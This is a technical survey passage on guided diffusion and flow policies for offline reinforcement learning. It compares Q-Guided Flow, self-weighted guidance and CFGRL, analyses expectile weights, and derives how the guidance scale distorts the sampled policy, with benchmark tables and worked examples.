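The main benchmark consists of 20 simulated manipulation tasks from OGBench, five in each of four environments. Every policy outputs five actions at a time and learns from a log of 100 million steps, and all methods share one critic, trained only on logged actions. Zhou and colleagues chose each method's scale separately for each environment, using two of its five tasks, and then ran all five with 10 random seeds. The success rates, in per cent, were:

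| Guidance | Cube-triple | Cube-quadruple | Puzzle-4x4 | Scene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Guided Flow | 70.1 | 6.9 | 47.6 | 87.0 | 52.9 |
| Q-Guided Flow with the Jacobian | 62.1 | 9.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 48.4 |
| Critic's gradient at the noisy action | 50.3 | 3.9 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 43.8 |
| Gradient of a critic trained on noisy actions | 37.1 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 85.9 | 42.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance (CFGRL) | 34.9 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 41.7 |
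| Gradient through the whole chain | 60.7 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 68.3 | 38.9 |

Q-Guided Flow has the best average, slightly ahead of the strongest method that pursues reward during training, at 51.1. It beats the version with the Jacobian in two environments and is slightly behind in the other two. Classifier-free guidance won by ten points on the scene tasks.

Two variants that limit the Jacobian's effect may partly explain why leaving it out helps, even though including it is mathematically correct. One adds a tenth of the Jacobian to the identity matrix, and the other keeps its rotation but discards its stretching. Both did about as well as Q-Guided Flow, which suggests that the problem is the size of the Jacobian's entries more than the directions it produces. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that a rough estimate of the clean action has an advantage over the full chain, because it ties the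 sampler less closely to the data distribution and leaves it freer to pick out the good clusters.

Using the gradient at the noisy action produced the highest critic values, above even best-of-N, but lower success rates than Q-Guided Flow because it exploited errors in the critic. In a further test on 25 tasks in which the robot must reach a given goal, the noisy-action gradient beat Q-Guided Flow on the easiest set, but Q-Guided Flow was the best method on the harder sets.

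The results don't settle whether exact guidance is worth the trouble, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test contrastive energy prediction. The critic trained on noisy actions in the table learns by squared error, which makes it the average-Q shortcut. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluating a critic at an estimated clean action beat this shortcut, while Lu and colleagues found the reverse. Either ordering could be specific to its setting, since the two experiments used different critics and tasks, and Zhou and colleagues added guidance to the velocity instead of the score.

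### Self-weighted guidance: one model for actions and weights

Tagle and colleagues obtain the exact term without a separate guidance network. They use a trained critic to calculate the weight of every logged action, then append it to the action as an extra coordinate, z = (a, w). An ordinary diffusion model learns to generate both together, so for a robot with an eight-number command, it denoises nine numbers.

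At each level the model predicts the noise in z_k. Rearranging the mixing formula turns this into an estimate of the clean vector, (z_k − σ_k·ε)/α_k, which for a perfect model is the average of all the clean vectors that could have led to z_k. Its last coordinate, ŵ, is therefore the average clean weight, E[w | z_k], which is precisely what exact guidance has inside the logarithm. The sampler uses

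ε_guided = ε(z_k) − ρ·σ_k·∇ log ŵ(z_k)

and discards the weight coordinate when it finishes.

The other methods evaluate the critic at the average action, which causes trouble because the critic is nonlinear and its value there isn't the average of its values over the possible actions. Here the model averages the weights directly. If going left has a weight of 0.9 and going right 0.1, a noisy action with a one-in-four chance of ending up on the left has ŵ = 0.3. The average action still points at the block, but this doesn't matter because the method never evaluates the critic there.

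Training uses the standard diffusion loss and only logged actions, whereas contrastive energy prediction has to evaluate the critic on generated actions. Sampling takes more computation because each step has to differentiate through the diffusion model. The predicted weight must also stay positive because the method takes its logarithm.

The sampler is exact at ρ = 1. Tagle and colleagues used this value on toy problems, where the samples closely matched the target for various values of β. For the robot tasks, they used scales of up to 30 and a bounded weight based on expectiles. Their method averaged 75.5 on D4RL locomotion and 75.1 on a set of maze tasks, while contrastive energy prediction averaged 86.6 and 78.3. They say the method gives up some performance for a simpler training setup. The two methods also used different weights and critics, so we can't judge from these scores how well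 either sampler follows its target.

### CFGRL: a label in place of a gradient

Frans and colleagues do without gradients of a critic or a weight altogether. In their method, CFGRL, the critic's only job is to label the log: o = 1 for an action whose advantage is zero or more, and o = 0 otherwise. During training, a random 10% of the labels are blank. The sampler then applies the classifier-free formula to the velocities:

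v = (1−ρ)·v(a_t, blank) + ρ·v(a_t, o = 1)

At ρ = 1 this imitates only the actions with the good label.

Ho and Salimans dropped the classifier because of noisy inputs and adversarial gradients, and CFGRL avoids an explicit predictor of good actions for much the same reasons. Frans and colleagues also compare CFGRL with a popular way to train a policy on weighted data, which multiplies each action's loss by exp(βA). A few actions with high advantages can dominate a batch under that weighting, whereas CFGRL weights every action equally.

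The binary label corresponds to a weight of 1 for good actions and 0 for the rest. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so in the ideal case every scale above 0 should give the same policy. Frans and colleagues point this out, but they found that changing the scale could improve performance in practice.

Another version, for reaching goals, needs no critic. It replaces the label with a state the robot reached later in the same logged attempt, so the network learns which actions tend to lead to that state. At ρ = 1 this is ordinary goal-conditioned imitation. With the scale fixed at 3, success rose from 13% to 37% on a task where the robot moves a cube using camera images, and from 4% to 30% in a giant maze. Success fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters.

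### Why a scale of 3 means different things

In some methods, the effect of a given scale depends on the units of reward. If all rewards are multiplied by 10, Diffuser and Q-Guided Flow need a scale one tenth as large to keep the same guidance strength, as does the ideal tilted policy. Contrastive energy prediction needs β divided by 10, which requires retraining the guidance network. CFGRL needs no correction, because multiplying an advantage by 10 doesn't change its sign. In self-weighted guidance, the effect depends on the weight function. An exponential weight is raised to the tenth power, while a bounded weight stays within its range.

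A classifier-free scale has no units, but its effect still depends on the data. In the simplest case, the actions labeled good and all the logged actions follow Gaussians of equal width. A scale of 3 then moves the mean three times as far as conditioning on the label alone would. If the good actions differ from the average by 0.1, the mean moves by 0.3, and if they differ by 1, it moves by 3.

Zhou and colleagues selected very different scales for different methods and critics. On the cube-triple tasks, with the same log and the same critic, they chose 3 for CFGRL and 0.06 for Q-Guided Flow. On the scene tasks they chose 5 and 0.12, and when they restored the Jacobian to Q-Guided Flow, its scale fell from 0.12 to 0.008. When they later trained a different critic for the goal-reaching version of cube-triple, they chose a scale of 3 for Q-Guided Flow, fifty times the earlier 0.06. A plausible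 explanation is that the two critics' outputs cover different ranges.

It also matters whether the guidance goes into the score or the velocity. By the conversion formula for straight-line flows, adding ρ·g to the velocity gives

v + ρ·g = a_t/t + ((1−t)/t)·(score + ρ·(t/(1−t))·g)

A constant weight of ρ on the velocity therefore equals a weight of ρ·t/(1−t) on the score, which is 0.11ρ at t = 0.1, ρ at t = 0.5 and 9ρ at t = 0.9. Zhou and colleagues introduce their scale as the power to which exp(Q) is raised in the tilted policy, but that definition would require adding the guidance term to the score. When a multiple of the critic's gradient is added to the velocity instead, the scale no longer equals that power.

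In the Gaussian example with Q(a) = a, the tilted policy moves the mean by ρσ². Solving the flow equation for Q-Guided Flow, with a perfect velocity and very small steps, gives a shift of

ρσ · ∫₀¹ dt / √((1−t)² + t²σ²)

With the Jacobian the shift is ρσ. For ρ = 4, the three shifts are:

| Spread of the logged actions | Tilted policy | Q-Guided Flow with the Jacobian | Q-Guided Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
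| σ = 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.23 |

The three roughly agree in states where the operators' actions varied widely. In states where the operators nearly all did the same thing, the tilted policy moves the mean by less than half a standard deviation, while Q-Guided Flow moves it by twelve. The same scale therefore takes the robot much further from the data in the states where the data cover the fewest alternatives. This may partly explain why the selected scales were so small.

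The scale's units also differ between methods. A score has units of 1/action, a velocity has units of action, and a critic's gradient has units of reward/action. A scale that multiplies the critic's gradient therefore has units of 1/reward when the result is added to the score, and action²/reward when it is added to the velocity. The table lists what the scale multiplies in each method.

| Method | What ρ multiplies | Where the result goes | Units of ρ | Meaning of ρ = 1 |
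|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, from Janner and colleagues | Gradient of the predicted return of a noisy plan | Mean of the next denoising step, after multiplication by Σ | 1/return | Tilt by exp(return), but only approximately |
| Contrastive energy prediction, from Lu and colleagues | Gradient of log E[exp(βQ)], from a guidance network | Score | None, since β carries 1/reward | Exact sampling from μ·exp(βQ) |
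| Q-Guided Flow, from Zhou and colleagues | Critic's gradient at an estimated clean action | Velocity | Squared action/reward | None |
| Self-weighted guidance, from Tagle and colleagues | Gradient of the log of the predicted weight | Noise prediction, after multiplication by −σ_k | None | Exact sampling from μ·w |
| CFGRL, from Frans and colleagues | Difference between the velocities with and without the good label | Velocity | None | Imitation of the actions with the good label |

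## Why can bounded weights need a large scale?

Tagle and colleagues tried self-weighted guidance on the D4RL robot tasks at scales of 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, although their sampler is exact at 1. The reason they give is that their weights were "bounded in range". They don't calculate the bound's effect, but a short calculation suggests that a scale of 15 is a fairly ordinary amount of guidance for their weights.

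### The expectile weight

The weight comes from a way of training critics. To estimate the value of an action, a critic has to assume something about what the robot will do in the next state. Assuming the best possible action is risky offline, because the critic may overrate an action that nobody logged. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) instead uses an expectile of Q over the logged actions. The τ-expectile is the number V that minimises

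E_μ[ |τ − 1(Q < V)| · (Q − V)² ]

where 1(Q < V) is 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.7, actions better than V count for 0.7 and worse ones for 0.3, which pulls V upwards. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the actions that μ can produce. For the robot at the table (Q = 8 on the left, 6 on the right), V rises from 6.5 at τ = 0.5 to 6.875 at τ = 0.7 and 7.5 at τ = 0.9. From here on, A = Q − V uses this expectile in place of the average.

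Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, asked which policy would actually earn V. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

E_μ[w · (Q − V)] = 0, so V = E_μ[w·Q] / E_μ[w]

with w = τ for actions at or above V and w = 1 − τ for actions below it. The second equation says that V is the average Q of a policy proportional to μ·w. This two-valued w is the expectile weight. The same argument works for other convex losses f, with the weight |f′(A)|/|A|.

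The expectile weight therefore describes the policy whose values the critic learned, which improves only modestly on the data. At τ = 0.7, the robot goes left 44% of the time under this policy, up from 25% in the data. Raising the weight to the 15th power gives a much better policy in this state, but the critic did not learn the values of that policy.

### How far one unit of scale can shift the odds

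In the tilted policy, guidance multiplies the odds between two actions a and b by

(w(a) / w(b))^ρ

With an expectile weight, the ratio inside the brackets is at most τ/(1 − τ). One unit of scale can therefore multiply the odds by at most 2.33 at τ = 0.7 and 9 at τ = 0.9.

Suppose the behaviour policy picks a good action 1% of the time and poor actions otherwise. At τ = 0.7, a scale of ρ = 1 raises the good action's probability to just 2.3%. A scale of 5 raises it to 41%, and a scale of 10 to 98%. Even with a perfect sampler and critic, the policy would choose a poor action more than 97% of the time at ρ = 1, because the weighted distribution still gives poor actions that much probability.

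Increasing τ would also widen the ratio, but τ would have to be 0.999997 to match the odds that τ = 0.7 gives at a scale of 15. Each new τ requires training a new critic, whereas the scale can be changed after training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* also warns that the optimisation gets harder as τ rises.

"Bounded" is not quite the right condition. What matters is the log-weight range,

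R = log(w_max / w_min)

taken over the actions that μ produces in a given state. To raise an action's probability from p to q, the scale must be at least

ρ ≥ [ log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p)) ] / R

For an expectile weight, R is 0.85 at τ = 0.7 and 2.20 at τ = 0.9. Raising an action's probability from 1% to 50% therefore requires a scale of at least 5.4 at τ = 0.7 and at least 2.1 at τ = 0.9.

An upper bound alone does not affect the scale needed, because multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the tilted policy unchanged. For example, suppose the weight is a task's probability of success, which can never exceed 1 but can get close to 0. If poor actions succeed one time in a thousand and the good one nine times in ten, R is 6.8, and a scale of about 0.7 is enough to raise the good action's probability from 1% to 50%.

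Conversely, an exponential weight has no upper bound but can still have a narrow range. If the advantages in a state differ by only 0.1, exp(A) has a range of 0.1, and the same shift takes a scale of 46. (The 0-or-1 label in CFGRL is the opposite extreme, with an infinite range.)

### The smoothed weight and its inverse temperature

The two-valued weight treats all actions on the same side of V alike. For their D4RL experiments, Tagle and colleagues therefore replaced the jump at V with a smooth curve:

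w(A) = (1 − τ) + (2τ − 1) · sigmoid(A)

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−A)), rises from 0 for very poor actions to 1 for very good ones. The weight still lies between 1 − τ and τ, but it approaches those limits only when the advantage is far from 0, so a unit of scale usually has even less effect than before. At τ = 0.7, actions with advantages of 1 and −1 have weights of 0.59 and 0.41, a ratio of 1.45 instead of 2.33.

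To compare this with an exponential weight, look at actions close to A = 0. There the sigmoid is 1/2 and its slope is 1/4, so w is 1/2 and its slope is (2τ − 1)/4. The slope of log w is the second divided by the first, (2τ − 1)/2. Guidance multiplies log w by ρ, so near A = 0 it acts like the weight exp(βA) with

β = ρ · (2τ − 1)/2

At τ = 0.7, a scale of 1 corresponds to β = 0.2, a very weak preference for good actions, and a scale of 15 corresponds to β = 3. Tagle and colleagues also used β = 3 when they tested an exponential weight, and 15 was their best single scale for the locomotion tasks. At τ = 0.9, a scale of only 7.5 corresponds to β = 3.

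Unlike the two-valued weight, the smoothed weight depends on the units of reward. If the advantages in a state lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight at τ = 0.7 ranges only from 0.45 to 0.55, and each unit of scale multiplies the odds by at most 1.22. If the advantages range from −10 to 10, the weight almost reaches its limits of 0.3 and 0.7.

### Good and excellent actions

The match with exp(βA) no longer holds for large advantages. The table shows how much each weight, raised to the given scale, multiplies the odds of an action relative to an action with A = 0. The smoothed weight uses τ = 0.7, and the last two columns show weights from the comparison below.

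| Advantage | Smoothed, ρ = 1 | Smoothed, ρ = 15 | exp(3A) capped at 80, ρ = 1 | Linex, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.61 | 0.0007 | 0.000006 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.82 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 54 | 80 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 133 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 1.40 | 155 | 80 | 372 |

Because the smoothed weight saturates, a scale of 15 strongly favors an action with A = 4 over one with A = 0 but barely favors A = 8 over A = 4. Making the A = 8 action ten times as likely relative to the A = 4 action would take a scale of about 227, far above any in the sweep. With the two-valued weight, no scale can do this, because both actions have the same weight.

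Saturation gives up some reward if the critic is right, but it helps if the critic is wrong. With the weight exp(Q), the one-in-a-million wild swing became as likely as going left at a scale of about 3.1. With the smoothed weight at τ = 0.7, that takes a scale of about 84. Even if the critic rated the swing at a million, it would still take a scale of about 82, because the weight can't exceed 0.7. With the two-valued weight, the swing never becomes as likely as going left at any scale.

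A fair comparison has to account for each unit of scale having less effect with the smoothed weight. To make the robot go left rather than right 95% of the time, exp(Q) needs a scale of 2 and the smoothed weight needs 11. The exponential weight reaches the crossover at about one and a half times the scale it needs, and the smoothed weight at more than seven times. The smoothed weight needs a larger scale but leaves a wider margin for error, at least in the ideal policy.

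### Exponential weights and the ablation

An exponential weight avoids the narrow range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* trains its critic with an expectile, then uses the weight exp(βA) to train its final policy. With β = 3, an action with A = 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one with A = 0, so a large guidance scale seems unnecessary.

A few actions can have very large weights, so Tagle and colleagues capped exp(3A) at 80. The weight reaches that cap when the advantage A exceeds 1.46. Like the smoothed weight, the capped weight saturates for good actions, but it can still fall almost to zero for poor ones, so its range stays wide.

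They also tested the linex weight from Hansen-Estruch and colleagues. It comes from training V with the loss exp(u) − u instead of the expectile loss, where u = Q − V. With its temperature set to 1, the weight is

w = |exp(A) − 1| / |A|

where A uses the V learned with this loss. For good actions, the linex weight grows almost exponentially. For poor ones it shrinks only like 1/|A|, so an action with A = −4 keeps a quarter of the weight of a neutral one.

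The comparison used the D4RL locomotion tasks, with the same network and training settings throughout and a separately tuned guidance scale for each weight. The average scores were:

| Weight | Average score |
|---|---|
| Smoothed expectile | 75.5 |
| Exponential, capped at 80 | 69.9 |
| Linex | 63.6 |

Tagle and colleagues suspect that exponential weights made training unstable. The earlier table supports this for the capped exponential. At a scale of 1, its odds are similar to those of the smoothed weight at a scale of 15, except for very poor actions, which are rare under both. If the two ideal policies are this similar, most of the difference in score probably comes from how well the network learned the weights.

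Self-weighted guidance is likely to be sensitive to this, because it uses the logarithm of a predicted weight. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when the true weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, but when the true weight is 0.01, it could make the prediction six times the true value, or negative. A bounded weight with a large scale may therefore be easier to learn than a sharp weight with a scale of 1, even when both describe nearly the same policy.

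The linex result is harder to interpret because the critic changed along with the weight. The shape of the weight may also be a problem. It would need a scale of about 5 to suppress an action with A = −4 as strongly as the smoothed weight does at 15. At that scale, an action with A = 8 would gain a factor of more than ten million over one with A = 4, so the critic's highest estimates would dominate even if they were wrong.

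Tagle and colleagues say the ranking agrees with Hansen-Estruch and colleagues, who also found the exponential loss unstable and the expectile strongest. But that earlier experiment compared losses for training the critic, and its best results came from executing the candidate action with the highest Q, so it provides little evidence about which weight is best for guidance. The 5.6-point gap between the smoothed and exponential weights in the newer ablation is better evidence, because both weights use the same kind of critic.

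### Is the learned guidance simply too weak?

Large scales were common long before anyone used expectile weights, so they may instead make up for learned guidance that is generally weaker than the theory assumes.

The corgi images from Dhariwal and Nichol needed a guidance scale of 10, although Bayes' rule gives a scale of 1. A classifier's probability for "corgi" can be close to 0 for most images and close to 1 for a few, so the weight's range wasn't too narrow. Either the classifier or the diffusion model must therefore have been inaccurate. When the diffusion model was also conditioned on the label, raising the scale from 1 to 10 worsened the Fréchet distance from 4.6 to 9.1.

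Later work shows how much the best scale depends on the classifier. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), the best Fréchet distance came at a scale of 0.5 with an ordinary classifier and at 1 with one trained to resist adversarial changes. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) compares ways of stabilising a classifier's gradients. One of them also enlarges the gradients, so it needed a much lower scale than the others. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) suggests that a low scale is too weak to move samples out of regions where the classes overlap. All of these effects could also occur when the samples are actions.

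For images, a scale of 1 should have been enough but wasn't, whereas for expectile weights it isn't enough even in theory. At τ = 0.7, perfect guidance with a scale of 1 would send the robot left 44% of the time, so reaching 95% requires a larger scale.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues use a method with no guidance network or guidance gradient. It draws several actions from the unguided diffusion model and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This did worse than always executing the action with the highest Q, most likely, they say, because the weighted policy still has some chance of taking a poor action. Weights that only slightly favour good actions can explain this result, but weak guidance can't, because the method doesn't use guidance.

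In toy problems from Tagle and colleagues, a scale of 1 was enough even with exponential weights, which is also evidence against weak guidance as the explanation. But those problems had two dimensions and a known weight function. On robot tasks, Lu and colleagues needed scales above 1 even with exponential weights, so weak guidance probably contributes there as well.

The scales chosen for the exponential weight in the ablation could help separate the two explanations. If the narrow range alone explained the large scale, exp(3A) should work best at a scale near 1. If learned guidance were too weak, exp(3A) should still need a much larger scale. Tagle and colleagues tuned those scales but report only the resulting average score.

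Their main experiments are a rougher test. They used τ = 0.7 for locomotion and τ = 0.9 for the mazes, where each unit of scale should have at least twice the effect near A = 0. Yet the median scale they selected was 10 for both groups. This shows that τ alone can't predict the best scale, but it doesn't refute the calculation, since the tasks also have different rewards and therefore different advantages.

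In the abstract of the journal version, Tagle and colleagues add that their method is competitive on D4RL "when using resampling", which means drawing several guided actions and selecting among them. Resampling might help because a saturated weight is almost the same for good and excellent actions. It might also help because the guided sampler still produces poor actions that the ideal policy would almost never choose.

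## Does the sampler produce the sharper policy the scale asks for?

In general, the sampler does not produce the sharper policy. Contrastive energy prediction and self-weighted guidance sample exactly from μ·w at ρ = 1, but at ρ = 10 they do not sample from μ·w¹⁰. This would be true even if every network were perfect and the critic's values were accurate for every action.

### The power belongs inside the average

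At ρ = 1, the exact guidance term is ∇ log E[w | a_k]. The tilted policy at scale ρ has the weight w^ρ in place of w, so its exact term is

∇ log E[w^ρ | a_k]

A sampler that has learned E[w | a_k] and multiplies the resulting gradient by ρ uses something else:

ρ · ∇ log E[w | a_k] = ∇ log (E[w | a_k])^ρ

The sampler raises an average to the power ρ, when it should raise each value to that power and then average. In general the two results agree only at ρ = 1 and, trivially, at ρ = 0. The proof of exactness by Tagle and colleagues therefore does not cover the larger scales they used on robot tasks.

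The two-valued expectile weight gives a sense of the size of the error. Suppose good actions have a weight of 0.7 and poor ones 0.3, and let p be the probability that a noisy action came from a good one. At ρ = 15, the slopes of the two logarithms in p are:

| Probability p of a good action | Correct slope | Slope the sampler uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
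| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.1 |

Integrated from p = 0 to p = 1, both slopes come to 12.7, the natural logarithm of 2.33^15, but the sampler distributes that total differently. It pushes too weakly while the noisy action is still likely to end in a poor result, when a strong push would matter most, and about eight times too hard once a good result is already likely.

Training on w^ρ would remove the error. For self-weighted guidance, that would mean appending w¹⁵ to each action, a number between roughly 0.00000001 and 0.005. The network would have to learn the kind of sharp weight that a bounded weight was meant to avoid, and each new scale would need another training run.

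The gap closes when μ is Gaussian and log w is linear in the action. The power then only multiplies the slope of log w, so both expressions have the same gradient at every scale. The earlier example with Q(a) = a meets these conditions, so a scaled sampler also produces its shift of ρσ².

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) explain in *What does guidance do?* that the sampler tilts distributions that already contain noise, whereas the correct procedure tilts the clean distribution and then adds noise. The order matters because the two operations do not commute. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) derives that classifier-free guidance follows the score of a tilted density at each noise level. However, adding noise to a single tilted policy would give a different sequence of densities. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*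 (2026) makes the same distinction and warns against inferring the final distribution from the score at each level.

The exact guidance term at ρ = 1 is the score of the noisy target minus the score of the noisy behaviour policy. Multiplying it by ρ gives the classifier-free formula. So with perfect networks, contrastive energy prediction, self-weighted guidance and classifier-free guidance are the same sampler for a given weight. The theory of classifier-free guidance at scales above 1 therefore applies to all three.

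### The puzzle of the binary label

CFGRL gives the clearest evidence that the sampled policy differs from the ideal one. Its label is 0 or 1, so the ideal policy is the same at every positive scale, yet Frans and colleagues got better performance by varying the scale. The improvement must therefore come from the sampler or from errors in the network. They list exact sampling among the idealised assumptions of their theory.

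The sampler alone is enough to produce an effect. Let P be the probability that a noisy action came from a good one. The correct term is ∇ log P at every scale, but the sampler uses ρ·∇ log P, which leaves a surplus of (ρ − 1)·∇ log P. A formula that Chidambaram and colleagues derive for two classes shows where the surplus points. Added to the score, it equals

(ρ − 1) · (α_k/σ_k²) · (1 − P) · (average good clean action − average bad clean action)

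with both averages taken over the clean actions compatible with a_k. So the surplus points away from the bad actions, and its size depends on how likely the noisy action still is to be a bad one.

If the behaviour policy is a standard Gaussian and actions are good above 0 and bad below it, the ideal policy is the right half of the bell curve, with its highest density at the boundary. Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A noisy action of 0.5 then has a 19% chance of having come from a bad action. The behaviour policy's score there is −0.40 and the correct guidance term is +0.59, for a net push of 0.19 to the right. At ρ = 3 the net push is 1.36, seven times as strong. For a noisy action of 2, the chance that it came from a bad action is about 0.02%, and the extra push from ρ = 3 is negligible.

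Scaled guidance therefore pushes actions out of the zone next to the boundary of the good region. As the noise falls, that zone narrows and the excess guidance fades for actions well inside the region. By then, the remaining steps are small and do not move those actions back.

This can easily help, because actions just inside the boundary have advantages close to zero, and if the advantage changes smoothly, actions further in are better. The sampler thus restores some of the preference for excellent actions over acceptable ones that the binary label discarded, but it does so by distance from the bad actions, without any information about how good the good ones are. If the bad logged actions clip the corner of the T-shaped block and the good ones clear it, increasing the scale sends the arm on a wider arc. When bad actions lie on both sides of the good ones, the surplus pushes towards the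 middle, which is probably the right place, but when they lie on only one side, it pushes towards the far edge of the operators' logged actions.

Network error is the other possible cause. The guided prediction weights the conditioned network output by ρ and the unconditioned one by 1 − ρ. If the two outputs have independent errors of equal size, the guided prediction at ρ = 3 has an error 3.6 times as large, but errors the outputs share do not grow. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* found that a large classifier-free scale bent the denoising paths away from the midpoint between two narrow clusters, and suggests that training with randomly deleted labels makes the method more sensitive than classifier guidance. CFGRL also trains this way, and its published results do not separate the effects of the two causes. Both probably contribute, but the boundary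 effect would occur even if the network had no error.

### Classifier-free guidance on mixtures

Chidambaram and colleagues studied the same effect in a setting where network error cannot be the cause. The two classes in their data do not overlap, so every point in the desired class has the same weight and the tilted distribution is the same at every scale, as with the binary label. Their scale w is zero for the conditioned model, so w = ρ − 1.

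When one class is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2 and the other on −2 to −1, guidance towards the positive class works in two phases. At first the sample could still belong to either class, so the extra term that guidance adds is large and pushes the sample well past 2. There, the chance that it belongs to the negative class is tiny, and the extra term vanishes. The ordinary score then pulls the sample back, but it reaches 2 so late in sampling that it stops there. As the scale grows, almost every sample provably ends up close to 2.

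The constants in the proof are so loose that it gives no information at scales anyone would use. For instance, the lower limit of the predicted interval is positive only when w exceeds e to the power 1,024. Chidambaram and colleagues say they did not try to tighten this. Their simulations are better evidence. They drew 500 samples from a two-dimensional version with two squares, and larger scales concentrated the samples on the side furthest from the other class. The best result came at w = 3, or ρ = 4. At larger scales, some samples fell outside the square.

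For two overlapping Gaussians centred on 1 and −1, nearly all samples provably end up beyond √w eventually. The tilted distribution also moves outward, because points further right are more certain to belong to the right-hand class. But its peak moves only about as fast as half the logarithm of w.

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) sought to explain, for Gaussian mixtures, why stronger guidance raises the classifier's confidence and concentrates the samples in smaller regions. Higher average confidence does not mean that every sample improves. According to *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025), guidance reliably lowers the average reciprocal of the classifier's probability, which depends mostly on the worst samples. For a policy with a good-action label, this would mean fewer actions that are almost certainly bad, although some individual actions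 would get worse.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, go further and derive the distribution that deterministic guidance actually samples from. In the notation used here, the density of a finished action a is proportional to

μ(a) · w(a)^ρ · exp( −½ρ(ρ − 1) · ∫ g(s)² · ‖∇ log E[w | a_s]‖² ds )

The first two factors are the tilted policy. The third is a penalty that accumulates along the path the sampler took to reach a. Here g(s)² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise at level s. Above ρ = 1, the penalty is heaviest for actions whose paths passed through regions where the guidance term is large. The penalty disappears at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1, and it has no effect when the guidance term is the same everywhere at each noise level, which is the Gaussian case with a linear log weight. In CFGRL, the first two factors do not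 depend on ρ, so the scale's entire effect in an ideal sampler must come from this penalty.

Jiang and Ma checked the formula on ten equally spaced points around a circle, where four neighbouring points had twice the weight of the other six. The ideal policy would keep those four equally likely at every scale. In 200,000 samples per setting, the least common of the four was 0.67 times as frequent as the most common at a scale of 3, 0.37 times at 5 and 0.10 times at 9. The outer two, next to the lower-weight points, were the ones that became rare. The formula predicted the frequencies to within about 2%. When Jiang and Ma moved more of the guidance to the lower noise levels, the ratio at a nominal scale of 9 rose to 0.81, so the imbalance depends heavily on when the sampler applies guidance as well as on how much it applies.

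As Jiang and Ma summarise it, *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) establishes that guidance recovers the correct conditional distribution as the number of dimensions in the data goes to infinity, with corrections to the mean and variance when the number is finite. An image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but a robot command may have eight and a chunk of commands perhaps a few dozen, so the corrections are likely to matter for policies.

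Everything above concerns deterministic samplers, such as the one used by the flow policy in CFGRL. Chidambaram and colleagues report that Bradley and Nakkiran found different behaviour when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so the formulas should not be applied unchanged to policies that sample that way.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that any nonzero error in the learned score can move samples entirely off the data if the scale is large enough. This can happen because the outward swing takes half-denoised samples into regions that hardly occur in training, where a network can be badly wrong and still have a tiny average loss. In their construction, a sample that strays far enough stops moving and never returns. The example is artificial, but the same swing in a guided policy would take half-denoised actions into regions where neither the policy network nor the critic has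 had much training. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest using the largest scale at which the path does not swing out and return, which worked on handwritten digits. On a larger and more varied set of photographs, the swing did not appear even at a scale of 25.

### Guidance from a single sample

So far we have assumed that E[w | a_k] is available to the sampler. Many methods for guiding images with a reward instead estimate it during sampling by drawing one or more possible clean samples, averaging their weights and taking the gradient of the logarithm. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse how this estimate affects the finished samples. The estimate correctly applies the power inside the average, so it would be correct at every scale with infinitely many draws, but in practice the number of draws is small, often 1.

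With k = 1, the estimate uses one randomly drawn clean sample, weighted by exp(ρr) for a reward r. The logarithm undoes the exponential, leaving ρ times the gradient of the reward at that sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the randomness does little harm because it averages out over many small steps. The bias remains, so the sampler behaves as if it followed ρ·∇E[r | a_k] instead of ∇ log E[exp(ρr) | a_k].

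For a smooth critic, the biased version is the gradient of the average Q given the noisy action, which is the same shortcut used in Diffuser's return predictor. The results were derived for images and toy data, but this part of the mathematics also applies to guided policies.

They work out the consequences for the earlier Gaussian example with the reward −(a − a*)². Let v be the variance of the clean action given the noisy one, and m its mean. The three versions of the guidance term then differ only in a denominator. Each is −2ρ(m − a*), times the derivative of m, divided by

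- 1 + 2ρv for the correct term,
- 1 + 2v for a term that is exact at ρ = 1 and then multiplied by ρ,
- 1 for the single-sample estimate.

When the action is still very noisy, v is large and the single-sample estimate is far too strong. The correct term is weaker because the clean action is still uncertain and can be steered later. An estimate from one sample can't reflect that uncertainty.

Solving for the finished actions gives closed formulas. Write x = ρσ². The correct tilt, as before, moves the mean 2x/(1 + 2x) of the way to a* and leaves a variance of σ²/(1 + 2x), while the single-sample sampler moves the mean by

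√(πx) · e^(−x) · erfi(√x)

where erfi is the imaginary error function, and leaves a variance of σ²·e^(−2x). At x = 1 (λσ = 1 in the paper's notation, in which σ stands for the variance), the mean moves 1.08 of the way when it should move 0.67, and the variance falls to 0.14σ² when it should be 0.33σ². The mean overshoots the best action once x exceeds about 0.85.

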